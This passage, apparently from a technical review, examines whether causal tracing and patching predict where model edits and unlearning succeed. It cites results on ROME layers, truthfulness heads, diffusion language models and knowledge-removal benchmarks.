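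ROME's success varied little between layers, with edits achieving over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a corrupted subject.

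They interpret tracing as showing where a fact passes through the model, and a successful edit as showing where a change can override that fact. An edit in one layer can overwrite information that the model gathers in several others. A large patching effect can therefore be accurately measured without helping anyone choose where to edit.

Successful edits are equally weak evidence that a component is important. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model by how well a simple classifier could read truthfulness from their activations. Shifting these heads' activations made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of shift at random heads usually did nothing. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and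 both came close to retraining the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own. The experiment shows that an edit can succeed at heads with no special connection to the behaviour, though it doesn't test patching, because the selection used an observational score.

Newer results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, causal tracing effects correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in many layers with weak tracing effects. The LLaDA result is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing improves predictions of editing success for a particular fact once the layer is known, because a method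 can find the best layers on average without helping to choose a different layer for each fact.

The layer that causal tracing identifies for a fact may change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16 for one wording, 12 for another and 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but they suggest why tracing helps little in choosing a single layer to edit.

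Researchers still use causal scores to decide where to remove dangerous knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated its scoring four times for each model and subject (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity). Rankings generally agreed better within a subject than between subjects, but they weren't identical. The scores are therefore reasonably reproducible, but this doesn't show that the highest-scoring parts are the best ones to change.

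Comparing two localisation methods can't settle that question, because both may be wrong in the same way. *LACUNA* (2026) instead trains new knowledge into weights that the researchers choose in advance, so they know where an unlearning method should act. Models may store ordinary knowledge differently, though, since normal training doesn't confine a fact to a chosen set of weights.
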